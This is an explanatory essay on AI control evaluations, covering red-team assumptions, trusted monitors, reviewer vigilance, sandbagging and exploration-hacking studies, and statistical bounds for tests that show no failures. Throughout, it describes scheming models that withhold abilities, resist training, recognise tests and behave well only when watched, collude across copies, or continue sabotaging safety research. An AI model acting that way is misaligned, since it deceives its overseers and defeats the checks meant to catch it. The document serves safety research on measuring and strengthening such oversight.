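Shlegeris now thinks it was probably a mistake to call these tests "control evaluations", and suggests "black-box plan-conservative control evaluations" or something similar. "Black-box" means that the evaluators judge the model by what it does, without relying on an understanding of its inner workings. "Plan-conservative" means that they are pessimistic about how well it plans, but measure how well it carries out the plan.

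The longer name is meant to separate the aim of making a catastrophe less likely if the AI is scheming from a particular kind of test that makes all the assumptions on his list. He says Redwood conflated the two. Developers can pursue the aim without the test. An experiment that measures how well a model plans, for instance, drops one of the assumptions and still helps estimate the risk.

He was also less enthusiastic about the assumptions than he had been a year earlier. A large part of their appeal was that a company could use them to argue clearly, in a way outsiders could check, that its AI didn't pose a catastrophic risk. He had come to doubt that companies would make such arguments. He had grown more pessimistic about strong regulation, and all the AI companies considered it too burdensome to be as conservative as he had proposed. If AI that surpasses human capabilities arrived within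 five years, he thought it more likely than not that no leading company would have clear evidence that its plan would keep catastrophic risk below 1% a year. He still thought that about half of control research should make these assumptions.

These reasons are political. They don't affect the validity of the inference from stronger to weaker opponents, but they make it less likely that anyone will require a developer to rely on it.

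Another of his doubts concerns measurement. He had hoped that the assumptions would spare evaluators from messy judgements, but several remained. Joshua Clymer, who sketched a control safety case with Shlegeris and UK AISI, reached a similar view. In Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, he recalls thinking of a control evaluation as a magical box that took in a red team, a protocol and some computing power and returned a reliable bound on risk. He no longer believes this, because evaluators make assumptions at every step. For example, they might choose tasks that reveal nothing if a real AI would carry out its plan over a longer period than they can simulate. He doubts that experiments can settle all such concerns, and he thinks people will be very uncertain about their control measures once AI systems match the best human experts and work much faster.

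### The optimistic assumptions in the same test

A safety figure depends on the AI's capabilities, the models and people defending against the AI, and the evaluators who count the results. Assumptions about the defenders and evaluators are often optimistic, meaning that if the assumptions are false, the protocol is less safe than the figure suggests.

One assumption is that the trusted model can be trusted. Suppose protocol P, which lets 8% of attacks succeed, relies on a trusted monitor, and there is a 5% chance that this monitor is also scheming and would let every attack pass in real use. Attacks would then succeed 50% of the time, as they do with no protocol, so the expected success rate is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 50%, or 10.1%. The evaluation wouldn't reveal the scheming, because the monitor could do its job properly throughout the test. Shlegeris calls deciding which models to trust very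 messy, and he suspects that the idea of a trusted model isn't robust enough to use by the time control is important.

Evaluators also assume that human review will be as accurate in use as in the test. In the invented case of the data-preparing agent, reviewers miss 0.5% of the attacks that reach them, and about 0.75% of all attacks succeed. Balesni and colleagues warn that reviewers can become less vigilant when the work is routine and nothing goes wrong for a long time. If the reviewers in the example came to miss 5%, the share of undetected attacks would rise from 1.495% to 5.95%, and about 3% of all attacks would succeed, even though the AI had not changed. Balesni and colleagues recommend regular simulated attacks, which keep reviewers alert and show whether they are getting worse.

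Finally, evaluators assume that they can recognise a bad outcome. Balesni and colleagues require that the developer has thought of every unacceptable outcome and that the tests are good enough stand-ins for the ways each could happen. They also require the safeguards to be in force at all times, which they would not be if someone stole the model and ran it elsewhere.

The table sorts the assumptions by the error that each would cause if it were false.

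| Assumption | Effect on the safety figure if false |
|---|---|
| The AI always works against the safeguards | Too low |
| It plans well without visible reasoning | Too low |
| Its copies coordinate perfectly | Too low |
| It knows the safeguards and the kinds of task | Too low |
| It attacks at exactly the best rate | Too low |
| The test measures the real AI's skill in carrying out a plan | Too low or too high |
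| The red team's best plan is at least as good as the AI's | Too high |
| The trusted model is trustworthy | Too high |
| Human review is as accurate in use as in the test | Too high |
| The evaluators recognise every bad outcome | Too high |
| The safeguards are always in force | Too high |

A developer can't tell whether an evaluation is too optimistic or too conservative overall by counting rows, because one large optimistic error can outweigh several small conservative ones. It also can't call an evaluation conservative just because the evaluators were pessimistic about the AI.

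### How a cautious 4% can turn out too low

Suppose a red team attacks a protocol 1,000 times and the evaluators count 40 successes, so the measured failure rate is 4%. The evaluators have good evidence that the red team is twice as effective as the real AI would be. They estimate the real failure rate at 2%, and present the 4% as a cautious upper bound.

Someone then checks how the evaluators counted and finds that the test detects only one in four successes. The red team had actually succeeded 160 times, or 16% of the time. The real AI would be half as effective, so the protocol would fail 8% of the time. The supposed upper bound of 4% was half the true rate, even though the evaluators were right that the red team was more effective than the real AI.

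In general:

real failure rate = measured failure rate / (a × d)

Here a is the red team's effectiveness divided by the real AI's, and d is the share of the red team's successes that the test detects. In the example, a measured rate of 4% means the real AI's success rate is 4% / (2 × 0.25) = 8%. The measured rate is an upper bound on the real AI's success rate only if a × d is at least 1. The red team therefore has to be at least twice as effective as the real AI if the test detects half of its successes, and at least four times as effective if the test detects a quarter.

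The correction could decide whether a developer deploys the system. If the highest acceptable failure rate were 5%, the protocol would seem to pass with its measured rate of 4%, but it would fail with the corrected rate of 8%. The measured rate would have to be 2.5% or less for the corrected rate to stay within the limit. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* permits a developer to cover some uncertainties with a safety margin, provided that the margin is large enough to keep the total risk acceptable. In this example the developer would need a safety factor of two, but it would have to estimate both a and d to know that.

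Evaluators can estimate d by planting successful attacks and counting how many the test detects. If it detected 25 out of 100, they would multiply the measured failure rate by four before adjusting for the red team's strength. But the planted attacks have to be as hard to detect as the red team's own. If they are easier to detect, the estimate of d will be too high and the corrected failure rate will still be too low.

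## Is the red team as capable as the AI it stands in for?

A red team is competitive if its models do at least as well against the safeguards as a real scheming model would. If it isn't competitive, the measured failure rate isn't an upper bound on the real one. But the red team doesn't have to find every attack. Suppose a scheming model would succeed 8% of the time, using an attack the red team missed. If the red team has a different attack that succeeds 9% of the time, the reported 9% is still an upper bound. If its best attack succeeds only 3% of the time, the reported rate is less than half the real one.

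### Planning and execution

A red team can be less effective than a scheming AI because its plan is worse or because its model carries out the plan badly. The plan is a small number of choices that someone can make in advance, such as which kinds of task to attack and how often. Execution means attacking each individual task.

Redwood's researchers argued in 2024 that the red team has to get its plans from somewhere other than the model, because the model could withhold its best ones. The model itself has to carry out the plans, because the evaluators are measuring how well it can do that.

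Differences in planning and execution roughly multiply. Suppose the red team's plan would work 1.5 times as often as the AI's own, but its model carries plans out only 0.4 times as well. The red team is then 0.6 times as effective as the real AI (1.5 × 0.4), because its better planning only partly makes up for its model's worse execution. If the evaluators measure a failure rate of 3% and miss no successful attacks, the real rate is 3% / 0.6, or 5%.

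A human red team should usually have the advantage in planning. It can spend months on a plan, study the safeguards in full, and practise against them repeatedly. A deployed AI has to plan while doing its job, may know less about the safeguards, and gets no practice. Redwood's researchers were somewhat worried that these advantages would make the tests too conservative.

They attached conditions to this argument, because an AI that can do a lot of secret research would no longer be at such a disadvantage. They wanted the AIs to regularly put their work into written documents, which would be their only long-term memory. They also wanted tight limits on communication between AIs that people can't read, and an estimate of how much the AIs could hide in the documents. They concluded that control evaluations can't demonstrate safety if developers can't set good enough limits.

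### When the AI plans better than its testers

The limits matter because even a tiny share of the AIs' work in a large deployment could add up to a lot of research. Redwood's researchers considered a six-month deployment in which AIs do the equivalent of 200,000 person-years of work. If the AIs could secretly spend one ten-thousandth of that on planning attacks and share what they learned, they would have 20 person-years of research. A red team would need 40 people working for the same six months to match it.

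An AI might also plan in ways that people wouldn't think of, even without secret research. Such methods are hard to elicit because a model can safely withhold them if it is confident that no human demonstration will contain them. They may also be unusually effective, because the people who designed the safeguards had familiar threats in mind.

Evaluators can partly compensate for a red team that may be less capable than the AI. They can let only the red team consult specialists with very unusual approaches, or tell the red team's model things that the real AI might know. If training reveals abilities far beyond human level in a field where success is easy to score, evaluators should stop assuming that the red team is competitive, because the AI may have similar abilities in fields that are harder to test.

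Evaluators can also check whether the red team was still improving when time ran out. If its best success rate in successive months was 3%, 5%, 6% and 6.2%, another month would probably add little. If it was 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%, more time might have raised it further. But the rate can level off simply because this particular team has run out of ideas, which is why Redwood's researchers recommended having several teams work independently before they share what they have found.

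### Hidden ability and taught ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show the full ability it has. It can fall short even when the model isn't sandbagging. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) notes that people have sometimes elicited hidden abilities from models long after release. Elicitation can also overshoot by teaching the model a skill it didn't have.

A control evaluation should aim to match what the deployed AI could do on its first attempt if it tried. This is a lower standard than the best performance anyone could get out of the model, because abilities that are hard for people to draw out may also be hard for the AI to use.

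Suppose the red team's model succeeds in 6% of its attacks before training and 14% afterwards. If it was sandbagging at first, 14% is closer to the truth, but 6% may be closer if the training taught it a new skill. Reporting 14% is more cautious, although it could lead the developer to reject a protocol that was good enough.

Evaluators could choose between the two explanations if they could detect sandbagging directly. But sandbagging is a gap between what a model does and what it can do, and *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that evaluators may not know what the model can do.

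*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested how well people could detect sandbagging. A red team at UK AISI and its partners prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. A blue team had 160 person-hours to work out which ones, without training the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that weren't sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

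Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability. This ambiguity matters less for a control evaluation, since the red team mainly needs a model that performs at full strength.

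*When does capability elicitation bound risk* (Clymer, 2025) suggests two ways to get indirect evidence of sandbagging without training the model. One is to check whether its scores depart from the trend set by earlier models, and the other is to check whether it fails at easy tasks while succeeding at harder ones. Clymer thinks sandbagging is easier to notice if the model underperforms on only a few tasks, and that ordinary training is more likely to remove it if the model underperforms on many. Sandbagging is harder to notice on unusual skills, where nobody knows what score to expect.

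### What fine-tuning can draw out

Evaluators can do more by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a particular kind of task. Stastny and Shlegeris explain in *Misalignment and strategic underperformance* (2025) that when evaluators have good demonstrations to train on, the model should end up performing at least as well as the demonstrations or as well as it can imitate them, whichever is lower.

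If a chess model trained on grandmasters' moves still plays worse than a grandmaster, it probably wasn't hiding grandmaster strength. If it plays as well as one, it might have been capable of more, and the demonstrations were too weak to show it. The same applies when a red team trains a model on its own attacks. If the model levels off below the quality of those attacks, the red team has probably found the model's limit, but if it matches them, the red team has shown only that the model is at least that capable.

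Even the first conclusion can be wrong, because an AI's best approach to a task may be very different from a person's. A model could do badly at imitating people and still do the task well in its own way. Clymer mentions that AI agents on one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did.

Varied demonstrations make it harder for a model to withhold a skill. Suppose a red team trains a model on 10,000 actions demonstrated by people. An approach that people would use once in 10,000 actions has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and one they would use once in 1,000 actions is almost certain to appear. A model that never used such an approach would therefore run a high risk of being trained to use it. There is no such risk for an approach that people would never think of, however many actions they demonstrate.

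When evaluators can check an answer but can't demonstrate how to reach it, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own good attempts. Carlsmith, in *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* (2023), gives the example of a computer that displays a blue banana only if someone has broken into it. People who couldn't break in themselves could still see whether a model had. He hypothesizes that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods can get a model to do any checkable task it is capable of, unless the model is wildly superhuman, but he was unsure whether this is true.

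The main argument for relying on training is that the model already has the knowledge, and training only has to bring it out. But training can only reward successes that happen, so a model can resist by avoiding the actions that would earn a reward, which researchers call exploration hacking. Carlsmith thinks this may often be a bad gamble for the model, because it can't be sure that people don't know how to do the task. If they do, they can demonstrate it and train the model on the demonstrations.

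Cost also limits how many abilities evaluators can draw out of a model. A comment on Carlsmith's post suggested allowing about 1% of the original training budget for each ability. At that rate, 1,000 abilities would cost ten times as much as training the model did. The commenter hoped that training against sandbagging on about ten abilities would stop it on all the others, but evaluators would need evidence of this before relying on it.

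In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could resist reinforcement learning. They trained a model to underperform on programming tasks whenever it saw signs of a safety test. The model's code normally passed about 65% of its tests, but only about 20% when the model underperformed. Reinforcement learning failed to restore the performance of the most thoroughly trained version, but supervised training on good examples from a smaller model restored it in about 100 steps.

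This is good news for evaluators who have demonstrations, but it depends on how well deliberately locked models represent real sandbagging. Jang and colleagues trained their models to underperform, and the models reasoned about it openly. In earlier experiments, where models had learned to imitate a weaker model, reinforcement learning largely succeeded in unlocking them. Taylor and colleagues warn that models like theirs may be easier to unlock than models that decide to sandbag for their own reasons.

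Results from one kind of sandbagging don't necessarily apply to another. In Hofstätter and colleagues' experiments, prompting recovered hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning worked against their hardest models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a way of adjusting a model's internal activity that recovered hidden abilities as well as fine-tuning did on eleven locked models. But the adjustments learned from models trained to sandbag didn't transfer to models instructed to sandbag.

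Choosing the training tasks involves a trade-off too. If they closely resemble the test tasks, training can teach the skill the evaluators only meant to measure. If they are very different, the model may do its best in training and sandbag only on the test. Taylor and colleagues found that training their models on tasks where they weren't sandbagging didn't restore performance on the tasks where they were sandbagging.

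Splitting a small collection at random doesn't solve this. Clymer imagines ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If a model sandbags on only one, there is a 50% chance that the task is in the test half, where training can't correct the sandbagging. If it sandbags on two, there is a 22% chance that both are in the test half. A larger and more varied collection helps only if the model sandbags on enough tasks for some to be in the training half.

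### Tests of ability and tests of tendency

Evaluators can use fine-tuning to find out what a model can do, but not what it would do without that training. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Hubinger argues that evaluators who want to measure how a model tends to behave can't first train it on the behaviour in question, so a model that recognises the test can act as if it were safe.

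He also thinks evaluators can't solve this just by making tests more realistic. A cautious model could pass the tests by treating everything as a test until it saw evidence of real use that no tester could fake, though it would miss some opportunities.

By 2026 models could recognise many tests. UK AISI found that neither of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 models spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But all the models it tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real deployment data when asked to. This doesn't show that they noticed the difference unprompted or behaved better because of it. UK AISI still treats this ability as an important limitation, because either would make the encouraging result less reliable.

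The result also depends on which tendency the evaluators measure, since a model that rarely starts sabotage can still be quite willing to continue it. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a set of forum notes on Anthropic's own tests, when an attempt to compromise safety research was already under way, Mythos Preview was more likely than earlier models to continue it.

Jang and colleagues looked for early signs of exploration hacking in leading models that nobody had trained to do it. Some of these models reasoned explicitly about holding back during training when they had enough information about their situation, and they did so more often when they had found the information themselves than when the researchers had provided it. The models could reason well enough to form a strategy but mostly lacked the tendency to act on it. This is a weaker safeguard than inability because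 further training could change the tendency.

Developers have to decide how much confidence to place in tests like these. In July 2026, Alexa Pan published an analysis for Redwood Research of Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview. It examines "assessment reliability", the probability that pre-deployment tests would reveal a misaligned model if there were one.

A simple calculation shows why this probability matters. If p is the chance that the model is scheming before anyone tests it, r is the assessment reliability, and the tests never raise a false alarm, then:

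P(scheming, given that the tests found nothing) = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

The table uses the earlier example, in which p is 0.2 and protocol P lets 8% of a scheming model's attacks succeed.

| Assessment reliability | Chance of scheming after clean tests | Overall risk with protocol P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 16.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 0.2% |

Tests with a reliability of 0.9 reduce the overall risk by a factor of about eight, while tests with a reliability of 0.2 hardly change it. Evaluators can't infer the tests' reliability from a clean result, because they would expect one both from good tests of an aligned model and from poor tests of a scheming one. They could estimate it by running the tests on models deliberately made misaligned, as in the auditing game, but real misalignment might be easier or harder to find.

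A model's abilities affect r too, because a model that can't keep a secret is easier to catch. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the report that Pan examined, assesses whether Mythos Preview can reason without leaving readable traces and whether it can keep secrets. If tests underestimate these abilities, developers will trust the tests of tendency too much. The report also describes red-teaming of the monitoring that Anthropic used during training. Three days after publishing the report, Anthropic clarified that the red team had tested only one key component of the monitoring system.

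A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog (2025) gives a more hopeful view of detection. It proposes that if an early human-level AI is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. That could be true even if assessments are not very reliable, because the technique might work only after deployment, or the developer might not have used it.

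### The dependence on capability evaluations

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies a premise in many safety cases, that if a model doesn't show an ability in tests, it probably can't cause harm with it. Critics of control object that control evaluations rest on the same premise, and so can't be better than the capability evaluations they depend on. They doubt that evaluators who don't understand what a model can do could be 99.9% sure, rather than 70% sure, that the red team has missed nothing, since the AI would need only one way past the safeguards that nobody had looked for.

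Defenders of control accept that good control evaluations require good capability evaluations, and one of them expects elicitation to be the main technical difficulty. But they think the standard for "good" can be lower than critics suppose. In their view, the red team only has to match what the AI could do by itself on a first attempt, and it needs a representative sample of strong attacks rather than a complete list.

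Suppose there are 20 attacks that seem equally promising in advance, and the safeguards stop the 19 that the red team tried. If the safeguards are general and the blue team hasn't tailored them to those 19, they will probably stop the 20th too. Even if they don't, a scheming AI that doesn't know which attack will work has only a 5% chance of choosing it, assuming that a failed attempt gets the AI caught.

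The 5% figure can't be used in a conservative evaluation, which assumes that the AI knows exactly which safeguards are in use. An AI with that knowledge might well work out which attack would succeed, and its chance of success would then be close to 100%. The argument from general safeguards is stronger, but it requires the untested attack to resemble the tested ones. One defender estimated a 10% to 20% chance that early, highly useful AIs would have strategies too unlike human ones for the safeguards to handle.

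The two sides also disagree about how broad an AI's advantage would have to be for it to be dangerous. Critics point out that a model could be dangerous if it had one exceptionally effective approach that worked in one important situation, even if it weren't better than people at persuasion in general. Defenders doubt that such an ability would appear before models are about as good as people at research. A red team's average results across many situations would be poor evidence either way.

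The closer the measured failure rate is to the acceptable limit, the more accurate the capability evaluation has to be. With a limit of 5% and a measured rate of 4%, the red team has to be at least 80% as effective as the real AI. With a measured rate of 0.5%, it only has to be a tenth as effective. This works only if weak elicitation makes the red team's attacks succeed less often, rather than never. If the model hides a skill that every successful attack requires, the evaluators will measure a rate of zero, and multiplying zero by a correction factor can't give the real rate.

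## How much does a test with no failures prove?

If a red team attacks a protocol 300 times and never succeeds, the measured failure rate is zero, but the real rate could be close to 1%. A protocol that lets 1% of attacks succeed will get through 300 attacks without a failure about one time in twenty. Evaluators should therefore report the highest failure rate that is plausible given the result, rather than zero.

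### The zero-failure bound

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the others. The chance of n trials without a success is (1 − p)^n. By convention, evaluators reject any value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The upper limit is the value that makes it exactly 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

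If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is very close to 3/n, unless n is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Evaluators need 299 trials without a failure to claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 29,956 to claim that it is below 0.01%. If one attack succeeds, they need 473 trials to claim that the rate is below 1%.

Medical researchers use the same formula when they see no cases of a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the example of a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take a protective treatment with the drug and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators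 also rely on the rule of three for side effects that nobody saw in trials.

In the 299-trial test, "95% confidence" means that a protocol with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time. The share of passing protocols with failure rates that high can be much larger than 5%. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 protocols tested fail 1% of the time, and the other 100 never fail. About 45 of the 900 will pass, along with all 100 that never fail, so about 31% of the protocols that pass will have a 1% failure rate.

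How much a clean result proves also depends on how well the test detects successful attacks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence of harm from medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If a control evaluation detects only a share d of successful attacks, the upper limit on the success rate rises to about 3/(n × d). If the test detects one success in four, 299 clean trials support only the claim that the success rate is below 4%.

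Evaluators can adjust for a weak red team in the same way, by dividing the limit by the red team's effectiveness as a fraction of the real AI's. This doesn't work if the model is hiding a skill that every successful attack requires.

A red team that tries several attack policies needs a full set of trials with no successes for each one. It doesn't need extra trials to account for the number of policies, because any policy with a success rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of failing all 299 of its trials. Choosing the attack with the highest observed success rate doesn't bias the result here either, because no attack succeeded.

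### From one task to a whole deployment

Redwood's researchers imagined a deployment that does 200,000 person-years of work in six months, across 200 million tasks. The company can afford to have people audit one million of them, or 0.5%.

A failure rate of 0.01% over 200 million tasks still permits 20,000 failures. If auditors checked a million tasks, recognised every bad action and found none, the limit for the whole deployment would still be about 600 bad actions. Redwood's researchers assumed that the company would use 10% of the deployment's computing power and labour for evaluation. If all of this went to 20 million trial tasks and none failed, the limit would be 30. Lowering it to one would take 600 million trials without a failure, three times the number of tasks in the deployment.

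However, the chance of missing a catastrophic attack matters more to the developer than the number of failed tasks. Suppose auditors check a random 0.5% of tasks and always recognise an attack. If a catastrophe takes 1,000 bad actions, the chance that the auditors miss them all is 0.7%. If it takes one, the chance is 99.5%. The failure rate per task is tiny in both cases, at one in 200,000 and one in 200 million, even though the audit protects well only against the first attack.

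Evaluators therefore have to judge whether a whole attack policy, followed over a whole deployment, would cause the unacceptable outcome before anyone stopped it. Each trial is then a full deployment. Evaluators can't run even one of those, let alone 299, so they have to measure the parts and calculate the rest.

Redwood's researchers suggest concentrating the trials on tasks where the policy attacks. If it attacks on one task in 10,000, a run of 10,000 ordinary tasks will contain about one attack. The red team knows which tasks the policy would attack on, so the evaluators can run only those and observe 10,000 attacks for roughly the same cost. They then put the results into a mathematical model of the deployment.

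In a simple model, each attack succeeds with probability s and gets the AI caught and shut down with probability c. Otherwise it fails unnoticed, and the AI can try again. If the AI has plenty of time:

P(the policy ever succeeds) = s / (s + c)

With 299 clean trials, s is below 1%. If c is 20%, the policy's chance of ever succeeding is below 4.8%. With 2,995 clean trials, s is below 0.1% and the limit falls to 0.5%. But if c is only 1%, the limit after 2,995 trials is 9%, because the AI can make many more attempts before anyone catches it.

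This calculation assumes that s and c stay the same for six months, that the AI learns nothing from its failures, and that the tested tasks are like the real ones. It also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is often doubtful when a harm requires several steps. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each succeeds 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack should succeed 0.1% of the time, so 300 full runs would probably include no successes. Testing each step 300 times would produce about 30 successes per step, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. But if the AI gets past the first step only when the reviewers are overloaded, the other two steps may then succeed half the time. The whole attack would then succeed 2.5% of the time, 25 times the estimate. To avoid this error, evaluators have to test each later step under the conditions in which the earlier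 steps succeed.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes another way to extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, fits a curve to the highest of these probabilities, and extends the curve to a much larger number of queries, which can be in the billions. The forecasts hold only if future queries resemble past ones and the test has reached the extreme end of the distribution. A scheming model that misbehaved only in situations absent from the test would violate both assumptions, so the method suits accidental failures better than deliberate ones.

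### Kaur's evidential ceiling

The zero-failure bound gives the failure rates that a clean result rules out. Evaluators may also want to know how much the result should change their minds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research arm of a security company, defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can shift belief on a fixed testing budget.

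Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the system has an elevated harm rate, p_u. Under the other, it has an acceptable rate, p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of seeing it under the first hypothesis divided by the chance of seeing it under the second:

Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Evaluators update their beliefs by multiplying the odds of elevated risk by the ratio Λ. If Λ is 1, the odds stay the same, and if it is close to 0, the result is strong evidence of safety. Suppose the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, and a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public benchmark. Λ is then 0.77. An evaluator who started at 50% for elevated risk should go down only to about 44%, because a clean result was likely either way.

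Solving for n shows how many clean trials it takes to bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold, τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)], or about −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

The table gives some of Kaur's results. The first row is the zero-failure bound. In the other two rows, the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate.

| What the clean result has to do | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
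|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out the elevated rate at 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Shift the odds tenfold toward safety | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shift the odds a hundredfold toward safety | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The threshold τ should depend on what is at stake. Kaur sets it at 1 divided by the product of the starting odds and the harm of deploying an unsafe system relative to the harm of an unnecessary delay. If the odds are even and an unsafe deployment is a hundred times as harmful as a delay, τ is 0.01, which requires the hundredfold shift in the last row.

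The formula also gives a harm rate below which no feasible benchmark can certify safety. If anyone can run at most 100,000 prompts, and the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, a benchmark can distinguish the two rates only if the elevated rate is above about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. In Redwood's deployment, that rate would produce almost 2,800 failures. Kaur argues that for rarer harms, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

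Kaur is more positive about benchmarks for common harms. If the elevated failure rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds toward safety almost fourteenfold. She concludes that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is true, but at that rate a single failure in 520 prompts is also evidence of safety, because an unsafe system would typically have failed about five times. Her comparison applies to deciding which of two failure rates a system has. If the question is whether the system can produce a harmful result at all, she agrees that one reproduced failure is strong evidence and a clean result is almost none. That is often the relevant question for a control evaluation in which one harmful result would be a catastrophe.

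Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. The harm rates are assumptions, because few estimates have been published. This is less of a problem for the formula than for deciding which column of the table applies to a real system.

### Telling safe systems from unsafe ones

A skilled red team can learn much more from each trial than evaluators can from a fixed list of prompts. To include such tests, Kaur replaces the two harm rates with q1, the chance that the procedure elicits harm from an unsafe system, and q0, the chance that it does so from a safe one:

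Λ = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A campaign is then one ninth as likely to fail against an unsafe system as against a safe one (0.1/0.9), so after one failed campaign, an evaluator who started at 50% for "unsafe" should go down to 10%. Kaur measures this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit is a twofold shift in the odds. The fixed benchmark, on which unsafe systems fail 0.1% of prompts and safe ones fail 0.05%, would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence.

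Now suppose the campaign would still succeed against 90% of unsafe systems, but against 85% of safe ones. Five failed campaigns together would then provide only 2.92 bits, less than a single one did before. If the two rates were equal, a failed campaign would provide no evidence. For Kaur, how well a test distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones matters more than its attack success rate.

Control evaluations can lose this ability when the red team has unrealistic advantages. If the red team can break protocols that would easily hold against the real AI, q0 is high. Its wins are then weak evidence that a protocol is unsafe, and a rare loss may be due to the red team performing poorly rather than to the protocol being good.

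To estimate q1, evaluators need a positive control, a case where they already know the right answer. Kaur suggests testing the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability. The equivalent for a control evaluation would be a protocol with a known weakness that the red team doesn't know about. Kaur says AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. She considers q0 even harder to estimate, because it requires a system known to be acceptable.

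A small number of controls leaves q1 very uncertain. If a red team beats nine out of ten deliberately weakened protocols, the best estimate of q1 is 90%, but the 95% lower limit is about 61%. At that limit, with q0 at 10%, a failed campaign would shift the odds by a factor of 2.3 instead of 9. Kaur uses 90% and 10% as illustrations and doesn't claim that any real procedure achieves them.

Evaluators also have to count the trials correctly. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts and chooses each one based on the last answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks counting each prompt as a trial is the most likely way for people to misuse her formula in the evaluator's favour.

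### When trials are not independent

Test cases often resemble each other. A benchmark may contain many versions of the same request, and a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of cases in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 29,956 trials that seemed to support "below 0.01%" are then equivalent to about 8,800 independent ones, which support roughly "below 0.034%". Kaur warns that this is approximate and recommends a statistical model of the groups when the correlation is large.

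Stronger dependence can make the usual calculation almost worthless. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which x is the failure rate and λ is the chance that another failure comes straight after a failure. The chance of n clean trials is:

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n − 1)

If the trials are independent, λ equals x and this reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, the system either always fails or never does, and the chance of a clean run is 1 − x however long the run is. The table applies this to a system with a failure rate of 1%.

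| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance of 299 clean trials | Clean trials needed to rule out a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 5% | 299 |
| 50% | 22% | 591 |
| 90% | 73% | 2,956 |
| 100% | 99% | No number is enough |

Evaluators rarely know λ, and they can't learn it from a test with no failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that such a test can even justify less confidence than a test with some failures. This may be because a failure followed by successes is evidence against strong clustering, while a strongly clustered system would usually produce an unbroken run of successes. The same study found that the effect of assuming independence ranges from almost none to very large.

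Even a modest doubt about whether trials are independent limits how much a clean result can prove. Suppose evaluators want to rule out a failure rate of 1%. They are 90% sure that the trials are independent, but think there is a 10% chance that a single hidden cause decides all of them. If a single cause does decide them all, a system with a 1% failure rate has a 99% chance of passing every trial. Its overall chance of a clean result is therefore at least 9.9% (0.1 × 0.99), however many trials the evaluators run. This means a clean result can't shift the odds toward safety by more than about a factor of ten.

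A scheming model could be such a hidden cause. If it decides once to behave well whenever it seems to be in a test, 30,000 good results are evidence of only that one decision. Kaur makes this point with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If evaluators can learn about a system's safety only through the model's choice of policy, the test results can't contain more information about safety than that choice does.

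Control evaluations avoid part of this problem because the red team chooses the policy. Once the model is told to attack, the evaluators can draw tasks at random, and whether it gets past the safeguards on one task may depend little on the result of another. The 299 trials then give a fair limit on the failure rate for that policy, as long as the model isn't sandbagging.

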